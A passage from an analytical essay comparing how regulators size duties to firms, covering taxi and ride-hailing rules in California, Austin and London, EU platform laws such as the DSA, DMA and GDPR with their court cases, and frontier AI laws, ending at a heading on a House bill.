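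The two regimes' inspection rules moved closer together. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Overview of Transportation Network Company (TNC) Regulations* (2016) requires a licensed garage to inspect each car every year or every 50,000 miles, whichever comes first, so companies can no longer inspect the cars themselves. A car that covers 60,000 miles a year now needs more frequent inspections than one that covers 10,000, as it should under a rule based on wear.

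### Fingerprints and the Austin vote

The argument over fingerprints lasted longest. A search by name and Social Security number depends on the applicant giving a true identity, while a fingerprint search can find a record under another name. The companies replied that fingerprint databases contain errors, such as arrests that never led to a conviction, and that the checks would slow recruitment. The seven-year limit also meant that a ride-hailing company could lawfully ignore an assault conviction from nine years ago, which San Francisco would see when someone applied to drive a taxi.

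The break-even reasoning for firms also applies to drivers. A fingerprint check costs the same no matter how much a person drives. If it costs $80, including the driver's time, that is about 3 cents a trip for someone who makes 3,000 trips a year and 80 cents for someone who makes 100. A city could reasonably exempt people who drive a few evenings a year, but the cost per trip is no reason to exempt full-time ride-hailing drivers.

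Officials repeatedly faced the threat that companies would leave. When San Jose required fingerprints for airport pick-ups in a 2015 trial, no ride-hailing drivers signed up. Uber threatened to leave Maryland in December 2016, and the state's regulator accepted name-based checks, according to the Eno Center for Transportation, a Washington policy institute. Houston insisted on fingerprints and kept Uber, though Lyft had left. Uber also operated in New York, where the city fingerprints all its drivers. Ride-hailing companies can therefore operate under a fingerprint rule, though a large city has more power to insist on one than a small city.

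In December 2015 Austin's council ordered ride-hailing companies to phase in fingerprint checks because it considered them more reliable than the companies' own checks. Uber and Lyft gathered signatures for a referendum to replace the ordinance and spent more than $8 million on the campaign. In May 2016 about 56 percent of voters sided with the council, and both companies suspended service within two days. Smaller apps that accepted fingerprinting replaced them, including a local non-profit called Ride Austin. A year later the Texas legislature passed a statewide law that required criminal checks but not fingerprints and barred cities from setting their own rules, and Uber and Lyft returned at once.

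This fits Wansley's warning that a young industry soon becomes strong enough to block regulation, although the companies lost the local vote and won only by going to the state. Austin's experience doesn't show whether fingerprint checks prevent assaults, because the city had its own rules for about a year and serious assaults are so rare that a city of its size would need many years of data to detect a difference.

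In November 2017, the California Public Utilities Commission voted unanimously not to require fingerprints from ride-hailing drivers, even though taxi drivers normally have to give them. The companies argued that the requirement would discriminate against minorities (Stewart, *CPUC strengthens ride-share background check, but drivers don't need fingerprinting*). If so, the fingerprint check for taxi drivers, which the decision left in place, discriminates too.

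### London's licence refusals

Long before Uber arrived, London had separate categories for black cabs, which can pick up passengers in the street, and private-hire cars, which must be booked. Uber obtained an ordinary private-hire operator's licence in 2012. Its dispute with the regulator, Transport for London (TfL), was therefore about one company's conduct under rules that also bound its competitors, including the legal requirement that an operator be "fit and proper".

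In September 2017 TfL refused to renew Uber's licence. It objected to how Uber reported serious crimes, how it obtained drivers' medical certificates and criminal record checks, and how it had explained its use of Greyball, software that could hide cars from officials. Uber appealed and kept operating. In June 2018 a magistrate granted it a fifteen-month licence with conditions, after the company accepted that the refusal had been right and described its reforms.

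TfL refused Uber a licence again in November 2019. A flaw in Uber's systems had let unauthorised drivers upload their photographs to other drivers' accounts, and on at least 14,000 trips the driver was not the one the passenger had booked. Some of those drivers had no licence. The flaw weakens the argument, which Posner accepted in the Chicago case, that passengers are safer because they see the driver's picture. Uber introduced new identity checks, and in September 2020 another magistrate gave it an eighteen-month licence. TfL itself granted a thirty-month licence in 2022.

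In this way, London got Uber to make changes without ever stopping its service. Its main advantage over California was that Uber's licence had an end date, so every year or two the company had to show that it had dealt with the previous complaint.

### Traffic deaths and assaults

Ride-hailing could reduce road deaths if drunk people take a ride instead of driving home. It could also increase them by adding traffic, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus and drivers cover extra miles between passengers.

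Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020), in *The Cost of Convenience*, found that the second effect was larger. They used the fact that Uber and Lyft reached American cities at different times. Their data covered large cities from 2001 to 2016, with eight quarters before and after each arrival, according to Chicago Booth's *Ridehailing services may be driving up traffic deaths*. Deaths and fatal accidents rose by about 3 percent, among pedestrians as well as people in cars. Miles driven, fuel use, delays and new car registrations also rose. The effects were larger in cities where many people had used public transport or carpools, which fits the idea that ride-hailing took passengers from buses. Three percent of the 32,885 deaths on American roads in 2010 is nearly 990.

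This method treats any change that happened when ride-hailing arrived as an effect of ride-hailing. It would mislead if the companies chose cities where traffic was about to grow anyway. The arrival date is also a poor measure of how many people used the service.

Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, obtained Uber's monthly ride counts for each census tract, a neighbourhood of a few thousand people. Whether Uber was available explained less than 3 percent of the variation in use between tracts. Their results were inconsistent and statistically insignificant when they used entry dates, as earlier researchers had, but with the ride counts they found that traffic deaths fell where rides increased, mostly at night and at weekends. They estimated that ride-hailing cut American alcohol-related traffic deaths by 6.1 percent and all traffic deaths by 4 percent.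 Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023) reports that a later version of the paper put the fall in all traffic deaths at 5.4 percent in the areas where the service operates.

Ride counts are a better measure than entry dates, and the timing supports the drink-driving explanation, so this seems the stronger study on drunk drivers. But the researchers depended on Uber for data. Comparing neighbourhoods can also miss congestion that spreads across a whole city, the harm Barrios and colleagues emphasised.

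Neither study tested the lighter rules. Both measured what happened when ride-hailing arrived or grew, while a regulator needs to know how the same service would perform with taxi-style checks. Their disagreement still matters, because stricter checks would probably reduce the number of rides. If rides fell by a tenth and the effect on deaths were proportional, Anderson and Davis's 4 percent estimate would imply some 140 more deaths a year, given about 36,000 road deaths annually. The other estimate would imply roughly 100 fewer. A background check's indirect effect on road deaths, through drink-driving and traffic, could therefore be larger than its direct effect on crime, but researchers disagree about whether it would raise or lower deaths.

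The main evidence on assaults comes from the companies. In its first American safety report, published in December 2019, Uber listed 5,981 reports of sexual assault in its five most serious categories during 2017 and 2018, or about one per 385,000 trips. Passengers were the accused in a large share of them. Uber also counted 19 deaths from physical assaults and 107 deaths in crashes, and put its crash death rate per mile at about half the national rate. Lyft reported 4,158 sexual assaults for 2017 to 2019.

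These totals depend heavily on what a company counts. Uber's three reports for 2017 to 2022 list 12,522 serious sexual assaults in total. In 2025 *The New York Times* found in sealed court records that passengers or drivers had reported sexual assault or misconduct on 400,181 trips in those years. Uber said about three quarters of these reports concerned less serious conduct, such as comments about someone's appearance.

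These figures can't be compared with equivalent ones for taxis, because no national body counts taxi trips or assaults in taxis. A victim may complain to the cab firm, the city or the police, who may not record that the assault happened in a taxi. Ride-hailing apps record every trip and make it easy to complain. If app passengers reported one assault in five and taxi passengers one in twenty, ride-hailing would look four times as dangerous even if the risk were the same. Crash rates per mile are also hard to compare, because taxis and ride-hailing cars spend different amounts of time driving empty. Drivers' safety may differ too. Luxor Cab told the California commission that taxi drivers had the highest risk of being killed at work of any American occupation. A service that takes no cash and identifies every passenger probably attracts fewer robbers.

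### Levelling down, levelling up, or sorting by function

Economists at the market-oriented Mercatus Center have argued that governments should equalise the rules by removing burdens from taxis. Their argument is most convincing for limits on fares and vehicle numbers. The National Academies' *Between Public and Private Mobility* (2016) notes that even the advocates of taxi deregulation in the 1980s concentrated on entry and prices and never proposed handing responsibility for public safety to private firms.

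A 2016 California bill would have moved taxis under the state commission, but Governor Jerry Brown vetoed it (Streetsblog Los Angeles, 2016). A 2017 law eased local control instead. The bill's amended text let taxi companies set their own fares below a maximum but kept fingerprinting and drug tests (LegiScan, *CA AB1069*). The main difference in background checks between taxis and ride-hailing would remain (Los Angeles Times, 2017).

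Chicago considered the opposite remedy in 2016, after the taxi owners had sued. Its proposal would have required a $600 licence, fingerprints and city inspections for ride-hailing drivers, and wheelchair access in 5 percent of each company's cars. Uber said this would "spell the end of ridesharing" in the city, according to TransitCenter's *Rules for Uber*. The council passed a weaker version without the fingerprint requirement. Levelling up makes sense when a duty's safety benefits outweigh its burdens, but the proposal treated part-time drivers like full-time ones, and the licence fee alone could exceed an occasional driver's monthly earnings.

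Bruce Schaller, a transport consultant, suggested basing the rules on what a driver is doing, according to a summary in Streetsblog California (2016). Dispatched trips, by taxi or Uber, would have light rules on price and the number of vehicles because customers can choose between companies. Street hails would keep fare controls and limits on vehicle numbers. Every driver would give fingerprints. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body attached to the OECD, also advised governments in 2016 to keep the framework simple and uniform. Schaller's plan is the most coherent of the three, since a booked taxi and a booked Uber pose much the same risks. But a taxi driver may switch between hails and bookings ten times in a shift, so at least the safety duties have to be the same for both.

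The taxi and limousine industry made its own demands in January 2026 in *Mobilizing for Fair Regulation & Competition with Transportation Network Companies (TNCs)* (2026), which its trade association's foundation commissioned from the University Transportation Research Center. The paper calls for uniform driver checks, training, inspections and insurance, shared responsibility for wheelchair service and equal access to airports, as well as lighter rules on taxi fares, vehicle ages and paint colours. Its survey drew 43 responses from taxi operators, 19 from limousine operators and 12 from insurers, which the paper acknowledges is too few for statistically significant results.

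Most of these demands are reasonable, but the one on insurance reflects the industry's own interest. It would let taxis carry the same lower cover between passengers as ride-hailing drivers. Campaigners against ride-hailing had earlier argued that the family of someone killed by a waiting driver should not receive less than the family of someone killed during a trip. A pedestrian is in as much danger from an empty taxi looking for a hail as from a full one. Requiring ride-hailing drivers to carry the higher cover all the time would also treat the two groups equally.

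### An expiry rule that might have worked

County transport planners estimated that by autumn 2016 ride-hailing cars were making about 170,000 trips within San Francisco on a typical weekday, roughly twelve times as many as taxis. The separate category was still in force in 2025. California had more than 500,000 ride-hailing drivers that year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Insurance's *SB 371* (2025).

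To revisit its rules, the California Public Utilities Commission promised a workshop after one year and opened further phases of the proceeding. Its *Proposed Decision on Phase II Issues* put some questions off to a third phase. Under all of these reviews, the difference between the regimes continued unless the commission acted.

A time limit would have been the simplest alternative. A four-year limit, like the one the European Commission allowed new phone companies, would have ended in September 2017, long after ride-hailing had overtaken taxis in San Francisco. A limit based on trips would have ended the lighter rules sooner. For example, they could have lapsed once ride-hailing carried as many trips as taxis. If each of the city's 1,976 taxis made 20 trips a day and 7,500 ride-hailing drivers made five each, taxis would have made about 39,500 trips a day and ride-hailing 37,500. Ride-hailing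 would then have nearly reached the limit by June 2014, nine months after the rules began.

Such a limit needs reliable trip counts. The 2013 rules required the companies to report them, but in January 2016 the California Public Utilities Commission held Uber's subsidiary in contempt over missing reports (*Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Finding Rasier-CA, LLC, in Contempt*, 2016). A regulator could end the lighter treatment of any company that fails to report.

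The default matters as much as the trigger. If the whole category had lapsed, thousands of drivers would have been working illegally overnight, so the legislature would surely have extended it. A more credible rule would set one standard for each duty, covering both taxis and ride-hailing, unless the regulator published evidence for a difference. On fingerprints, the commission would then have had to explain why a taxi driver needs a stricter check than a ride-hailing driver who carries the same number of passengers.

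An expiry date would sometimes have helped the companies. In 2014 the legislature required $1 million of cover for passengers hurt by a driver with too little insurance or none. According to the committee's analysis, no data existed then to show the right amount. A 2017 state study found that these claims were larger on average than other injury claims and called the cover essential. Uber complained that compulsory insurance of all kinds took 45 percent of a typical Los Angeles fare in May 2025. That year, after the companies had paid for the $1 million cover for eleven years, the legislature cut it to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per incident, as Counsel Stack's *California § 5433* shows. The new limits reflected bargaining as well as data. Claims data suggested that about 40 percent of claims would exceed the limits of $50,000 per person and $100,000 per incident in an earlier version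 of the bill. The share above the final limits should be smaller, but passengers or their own insurers will still bear part of the cost.

### Driverless taxis

California treated the next newcomers, driverless taxi companies, much more strictly. To carry paying passengers without a driver, a company needs permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the car may use public roads, first with a safety driver, then without one, then commercially. The utilities commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and, later, whether it may charge them. The company must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, while a ride-hailing trip needs $1 million of insurance. It must report collisions to the DMV, and since 2021 a federal order has also required operators of automated cars to report crashes. Uber's human drivers face no comparable federal order.

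In August 2023 the commission let Waymo, a sister company of Google, and Cruise, which General Motors controlled, charge fares at all hours throughout San Francisco. That October a Cruise car hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. The commission had taken about sixteen months after the first reports fell due to hold Uber's subsidiary in contempt. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's service in 2024.

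The permits still apply in 2026. Driverless cars have no driver to ticket, so a 2024 state law has allowed police officers since July 2026 to send a notice to the manufacturer when they see one break a traffic rule. Which rules apply to a company still depends on who is legally driving. In 2025 Tesla began carrying passengers around San Francisco under an ordinary charter-party permit, with a person in the driver's seat supervising its software.

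Heavier duties make sense here because a software fault can affect every car in the fleet on the same day, whereas a dangerous habit in one of Uber's human drivers affects one car. The staged permits also let a company earn wider permission with its record. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had about 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That is useful evidence about injuries, though it comes from the company. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, because at the national rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused fewer than one over the same distance.

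If the result holds up, the strictest rules now apply to the safer cars, which is the bias against new products that Huber described. California has set no mileage or crash rate at which the extra reporting would end, so a driverless company with an excellent record could have to meet a newcomer's duties for as long as Uber has kept the benefits of being treated as one.

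## Online platforms: heavier duties above a size line

In 2022 the European Union adopted two laws for online services that, unlike California's ride-hailing rules, give a company more duties as it gains users. The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts heavier duties on large services because more people can come to harm through them. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts duties on a few large companies, which it calls gatekeepers, so that smaller rivals can compete with them.

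| | Digital Services Act | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the EU | 45 million a month | 45 million a month and 10,000 business users a year, three years running |
| Money | no test | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of three years, or a market value of €75 billion |
| Main duties | yearly risk assessment, steps to reduce the risks, yearly outside audit | open messaging apps to rivals, let users choose their apps, don't favour own services |
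| What a company can contest | the user count | the count, and whether it is really a gatekeeper |
| Maximum fine | 6 percent of worldwide turnover | 10 percent, or 20 for repeat offences |

### Harm that grows with reach

The DSA requires any company that hosts users' posts, even a one-person forum, to let people report illegal content and to give reasons when it removes something. Online platforms have further duties, such as handling complaints, labelling advertisements and protecting children. Firms with fewer than 50 employees and a yearly turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million are exempt from most of these duties, and a firm that outgrows the exemption keeps it for another twelve months.

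A platform with 45 million users loses the small-firm exemption, even if it has only ten employees. The largest services must assess risks including illegal content, effects on minors and on mental health, and threats to elections and public security. They must also give vetted researchers access to data and offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

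The break-even reasoning for appliance makers also applies to platforms. Suppose that each year the assessment and audit cost a service €4 million, whatever its size, and prevent 20 cents of harm per user. The break-even size is then 20 million users. At a service with 45 million users, they would prevent €9 million of harm for €4 million. Across ten services with 4.5 million users each, they would prevent the same amount of harm but cost €40 million.

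The EU's line is a tenth of its population, as PPC Land's *Court upholds Zalando very large online platform status* notes, and wasn't reached by a calculation like this. As a result, a recipe site with 50 million users has the full set of duties, while a forum whose 50,000 members swap instructions for making weapons has only the basic ones.

### Zalando, Amazon and the user count

Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, sells its own stock and lets other firms sell through its site. Only the second activity makes it an online platform under the DSA. Zalando therefore claimed about 30 million platform users, a figure it based on the value of the other firms' sales. The Commission counted all 83 million users of the site.

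The General Court, the first court to hear companies' challenges to Commission decisions, dismissed Zalando's case in September 2025. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Commission could assume that all of Zalando's visitors had seen other firms' offers because Zalando could not tell which ones had. This seems fair, since somebody who buys a Zalando coat may well have scrolled past other sellers' coats before buying it.

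Zalando also argued that the threshold breached legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality. The judges rejected all three arguments because a marketplace of that size can bring dangerous or illegal products to a large part of the population. Courthouse News reported that they thought it reasonable to rely on a simple user threshold. Zalando said it would appeal, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge*.

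Amazon had a stronger equal-treatment complaint. When it sued in 2023, it said that it wasn't the largest retailer in any EU country where it operated, and that the Commission hadn't designated any of the retailers that were. It also argued that the duties violated its freedom to conduct a business. The General Court dismissed the case in *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025). The court accepted that the duties interfere with that freedom, since they can be expensive and disruptive, but found that legislators had made no manifest error in deciding that marketplaces with over 45 million users may pose risks to society as a whole.

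"No manifest error" is a lenient standard. Barcelona lost its cap on private-hire cars under the proportionality test because it had no study of their effect on traffic. EU legislators did not need a study showing that risk rises sharply at 45 million users, or that a retailer's website is as risky as a social network. When EU judges review EU legislation, their test is fairly close to American rational-basis review.

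It is hard to measure whether a platform meets the threshold. The company behind Stripchat, a live-video site for adults, reported about 31 million monthly users after removing duplicates and then deducting 49 percent for people who had looked at one page and left. The Commission refused the second deduction because its own figure already left out barely active visitors, and it counted about 62 million. In 2024 the company recalculated and got 37 million. In October 2026 the General Court held that the Commission may reject a company's figure if it gives sufficient reasons, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission can prescribe a counting method but has not done so.

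### Gatekeepers and how to escape the label

The DMA deals with a different problem, which is that a service that gets large early can be hard to dislodge even if a newcomer builds something better, because users and businesses attract each other. Ordinary competition law lets the Commission act only after a company has misbehaved and each case has been through a long investigation. The DMA instead sets duties in advance for "core platform services", which include search engines, social networks and app stores.

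A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, run a service that is an important gateway between businesses and users, and have an "entrenched and durable" position, or be about to gain one. Reaching the figures in the table creates only a presumption that a company meets these requirements. A small software firm needs no exemption because it is far below those figures. If the Commission expects a company to become entrenched soon, it can impose some of the duties early.

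A company that meets the thresholds must notify the Commission. If it wants to rebut the presumption that it fits the definition, it must submit its arguments with the notification and show that, exceptionally, it does not fit. The Commission can reject arguments that do not "manifestly" call the presumption into question. If the arguments do, it can open a market investigation before deciding.

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and its browser, Edge, both had enough users to be presumed gateways, but the Commission decided in 2024 that they were not. Microsoft had produced data showing that Bing accounted for 3.6 percent of search activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search, and that Edge was ten times smaller than Google's browser, Chrome.

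### TikTok as challenger and gatekeeper

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, launched the app in the EU in its current form in August 2018. By 2022 TikTok had 125 million monthly EU users, and in September 2023 the Commission designated ByteDance a gatekeeper. According to Mondaq's *First DMA Ruling*, it was the only gatekeeper whose EU revenue was below €7.5 billion. It qualified on its market value of more than €75 billion. Its designation therefore depended on whether size was measured by sales or valuation, the same choice that separated the AI laboratory from the accounting firm in the earlier example.

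ByteDance argued before the General Court that TikTok was a challenger and so could not be a gatekeeper. It said that Meta, with Reels, and Google's parent Alphabet, with Shorts, had copied TikTok's short videos and grown quickly at its expense, and that many users and advertisers had left. ByteDance added that compliance would cost it a lot and make it harder to enter new markets. Business Day's *EU court rules TikTok owner ByteDance must keep gatekeeper label* (2024) reported its claim that the designation could protect dominant companies from newer competitors, which would defeat the purpose of the law.

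The General Court of the European Union dismissed the challenge in *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024). It agreed that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but held that a challenger can become a gatekeeper and that TikTok had done so by reaching half the size of Facebook and of Instagram in a few years. Far more people had joined TikTok than left it. Meta and Alphabet were gatekeepers themselves, so their success with Reels and Shorts did not show that an outsider could compete with TikTok.

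This last point is the most persuasive part of the judgment, because three very large firms can compete fiercely for one another's users while the market stays closed to newcomers. The comparison of sizes is also convincing, since even a rule that exempted any service less than a third the size of its largest rival would have covered TikTok.

The judges' reasoning on compliance costs was less satisfying. They held that the Commission could disregard ByteDance's argument because it concerned the aims of the law and not one of the three presumptions. Nobody therefore weighed whether duties written for Google would slow down the company best placed to take users from Meta. ByteDance also hurt its own case by waiting until it was in court to compare TikTok with Pinterest and LinkedIn, which was too late. The court found that the Commission had wrongly treated TikTok's advertising revenue as irrelevant,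 but this did not change the result because ByteDance's figures were too weak.

Telephone regulators struggled to decide how long a company should count as a new entrant. In effect, the DMA treats a company as one until its service has been above the user thresholds for three years. TikTok passed 45 million users in 2020 and stayed above that level, so the presumption applied in 2023. The three years begin only when the service becomes large, so a start-up that grows slowly for ten years uses up none of that time.

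ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which heard the case in May 2026. ByteDance's lawyer said that 70 to 80 percent of TikTok users also use several other platforms, so businesses could reach them elsewhere (Foo 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). The Commission's lawyer replied that particular groups may still depend on TikTok. By ByteDance's percentages and its 2022 user count, the remaining 20 to 30 percent, who used at most one other platform, came to 25 to 37 million people.

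On 15 October 2026 the court's adviser, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, recommended that the judges dismiss ByteDance's appeal. The judges follow such opinions in about four cases out of five and were expected to rule within months, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. Schrepel's *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (2026) points out that the opinion covers only part of the appeal. Biondi would let a company rebut the presumption by showing a "high degree of plausibility", which is harder than raising doubts but easier than proving its case with near certainty. A future challenger with better data might therefore do better than ByteDance. Meta won a partial victory against the Commission in a DMA case in June 2026 (Euronews, *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission*, 2026), and in October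 it was still contesting the gatekeeper label for Messenger and Marketplace.

### One rule for nearly every firm

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to almost any organisation that handles personal data about people in the EU. Its main exemption for small firms spares those with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of how they use data. The exemption doesn't cover firms that process data regularly, so a three-person company with user accounts gets little from it. Compliance has economies of scale, so one would expect the law to hurt small firms most. Economists have looked for that effect in three places.

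Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. They argued that fewer launches mean fewer successful apps, because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. Using a model of supply and demand, they estimated that the law cut app use and consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run.

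The fall is striking, but the app store serves the whole world, so there was no unaffected group of apps for a clean comparison. Google also tightened its technical requirements for new apps in August 2018, three months after the GDPR took effect. The long-run estimate depends on the model and leaves out any gains in privacy.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracks which outside vendors of advertising, visitor statistics and similar services more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the law took effect. A week afterwards, the websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors, and the vendor market had become 17 percent more concentrated.

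Economists usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares. Suppose one vendor has 400 contracts with websites and six others have 100 each. The index is 0.4² + 6 × 0.1² = 0.22. If the large vendor then loses 10 contracts and the small ones lose 140 between them, the total number of contracts falls by 15 percent, but the index rises by 18 percent to about 0.26. The large vendor has lost business but gained market share. Peukert and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, found this pattern at Google, which lost relatively less than other vendors.

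By the end of 2018, the overall changes that Johnson and colleagues measured had disappeared, except in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. Much of the initial change may therefore have been due to caution in the first months of a new law.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture funding in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect in May 2018. Relative to American firms, European technology firms' weekly deals fell by 17.6 percent and their average deal size fell by 39.6 percent. If both estimates applied to the same firms, total funding would have been about half of what it would otherwise have been, which is hard to attribute to a privacy law within a few months. A few very large American deals can change the average substantially. If investors switched from European firms to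 American ones, the comparison also counts the same money twice, as a loss on one side and a gain on the other.

These studies make it plausible that a uniform rule with high fixed costs hurts small and new firms, at least at first. But they compare the GDPR with no GDPR, not with a version that exempts small firms. Such an exemption might not have helped small vendors, because websites must choose vendors that can guarantee proper handling of personal data. A site's manager might still choose Google over an exempt vendor.

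Small firms can also do great harm with data. Before the GDPR, a personality quiz that about 270,000 Facebook users installed collected data on up to 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate, and the data went to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. An exemption based on staff or revenue would have exempted the quiz's developer. Basing it on the number of people whose data a firm holds would have kept the developer subject to the rules while still exempting a small shop with a mailing list.

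### ChatGPT under both laws

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, and the forum Reddit and the games platform Roblox as very large platforms. All three must meet the extra duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot with such a designation. The Commission designated it because it answers questions partly by searching the web, which makes it a "hybrid service", according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

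OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold. That rose to 120.4 million six months later and 159.1 million by March 2026. The heavier duties will thus start more than a year after ChatGPT clearly passed the threshold. Such a delay does little harm when a service grows by a few percent a year, but ChatGPT search's EU users nearly quadrupled in a year.

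The DMA treats the same service as a newcomer. OpenAI is not a gatekeeper, and chatbots with a search function can qualify for the search data that the Commission ordered Google to share with rivals in July 2026. *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the Commission, in its first review of the law, published in April, decided against adding generative AI to the list of core platform services, though many of those consulted wanted the law to cover AI. The Commission could still designate a chatbot as a search engine. If ChatGPT's search function first passed the DMA's user thresholds in 2025, the presumption that it is entrenched could not apply before 2028, although the Commission could investigate sooner.

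A regulator can consistently treat OpenAI as large under one law and as a challenger under the other, because ChatGPT can expose 159 million people to bad medical advice and still need Google's data to compete in search. But a "search engine" designation fits a chatbot awkwardly. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who had argued for this classification three years earlier, note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the people who use the search function are only part of ChatGPT's audience. Someone who discusses suicidal thoughts with the chatbot may never trigger a web search. The Commission can examine the systems behind ChatGPT, but it has not yet settled how far the duties apply to such conversations.

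## Which companies frontier AI laws cover

The EU decides which duties OpenAI owes as a search engine by counting ChatGPT's users. Laws written for frontier AI mostly measure two other things, the computing that went into a model and the developer's revenue. Three American states have passed such laws, the EU has rules for general-purpose models in its AI Act, and the House of Representatives has a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act. This is where they stood in early December 2026:

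| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue the year before | everyone above the compute line: a report at each release, incident reports. Above the revenue line: a published safety framework, summaries of risks from internal use | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
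| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | close to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | any general-purpose model; heavier duties above 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission designates the model | everyone: documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training data. Heavier: testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | August 2025; August 2027 for models already on the market |
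| FRONTIER Act (House bill as introduced) | 10^26 FLOP; two higher tiers set by revenue and AI spending together | lowest tier: release and incident reports. Middle: framework and yearly audit. Top: continuous outside assessment | not law |

### California's pattern and the states that copied it

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer above the revenue threshold must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model poses such a risk, how it responds if one does, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer must follow its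 framework, but the law sets no safety standard of its own.

Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties under California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must post a report on its website giving each model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. But the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers.

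The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* reports that the amendment replaced this spending threshold with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A laboratory that had spent $300 million on training and sold nothing would have faced the stricter rules under the original text, but does not under the amended one. Hochul had objected that the bill lacked specificity, and matching California saves companies from following two sets of definitions.

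New York gave its officials more power than California gave its own. The Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, can write detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Those rules could settle much that the statute leaves to the companies.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first of the state laws to make developers hire an independent auditor. From 2028, the auditor will check each year whether the developer follows its own framework. Developers must also report incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI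 Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that most of the duties apply only to large developers.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models operate in all three states. That is probably right for large developers, but laboratories below the revenue threshold have to do little more than publish a web page at each release and report incidents.

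### The EU's lower line

The AI Act sets its line for heavier duties at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, and has no revenue test. A model above the line is presumed to carry "systemic risk", but the company can argue that it doesn't, as companies presumed to be gatekeepers can. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. No American law allows this kind of designation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

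Small firms get some relief. The Act's preamble says that small and medium-sized firms should have simplified ways to comply, without excessive cost, and the Act says that codes of practice should allow for company size. But a small developer of a very large model is not exempt. Developers who publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from the documentation duties, but only if their model poses no systemic risk.

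The EU gives the extra time to individual models. Those on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while models released later must comply immediately. This is the temporary grandfathering described at the start. A laboratory that released its first model in September 2025 had to produce its documentation at once, while a rival had nearly two more years to document a model released that July. Shavell's argument supports some delay here, because records of training data are hard to reconstruct if no one kept them. But a yearly risk test costs about the same for an old model as for a new one, so on his reasoning that duty should have applied to both from the same day.

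### The House bill

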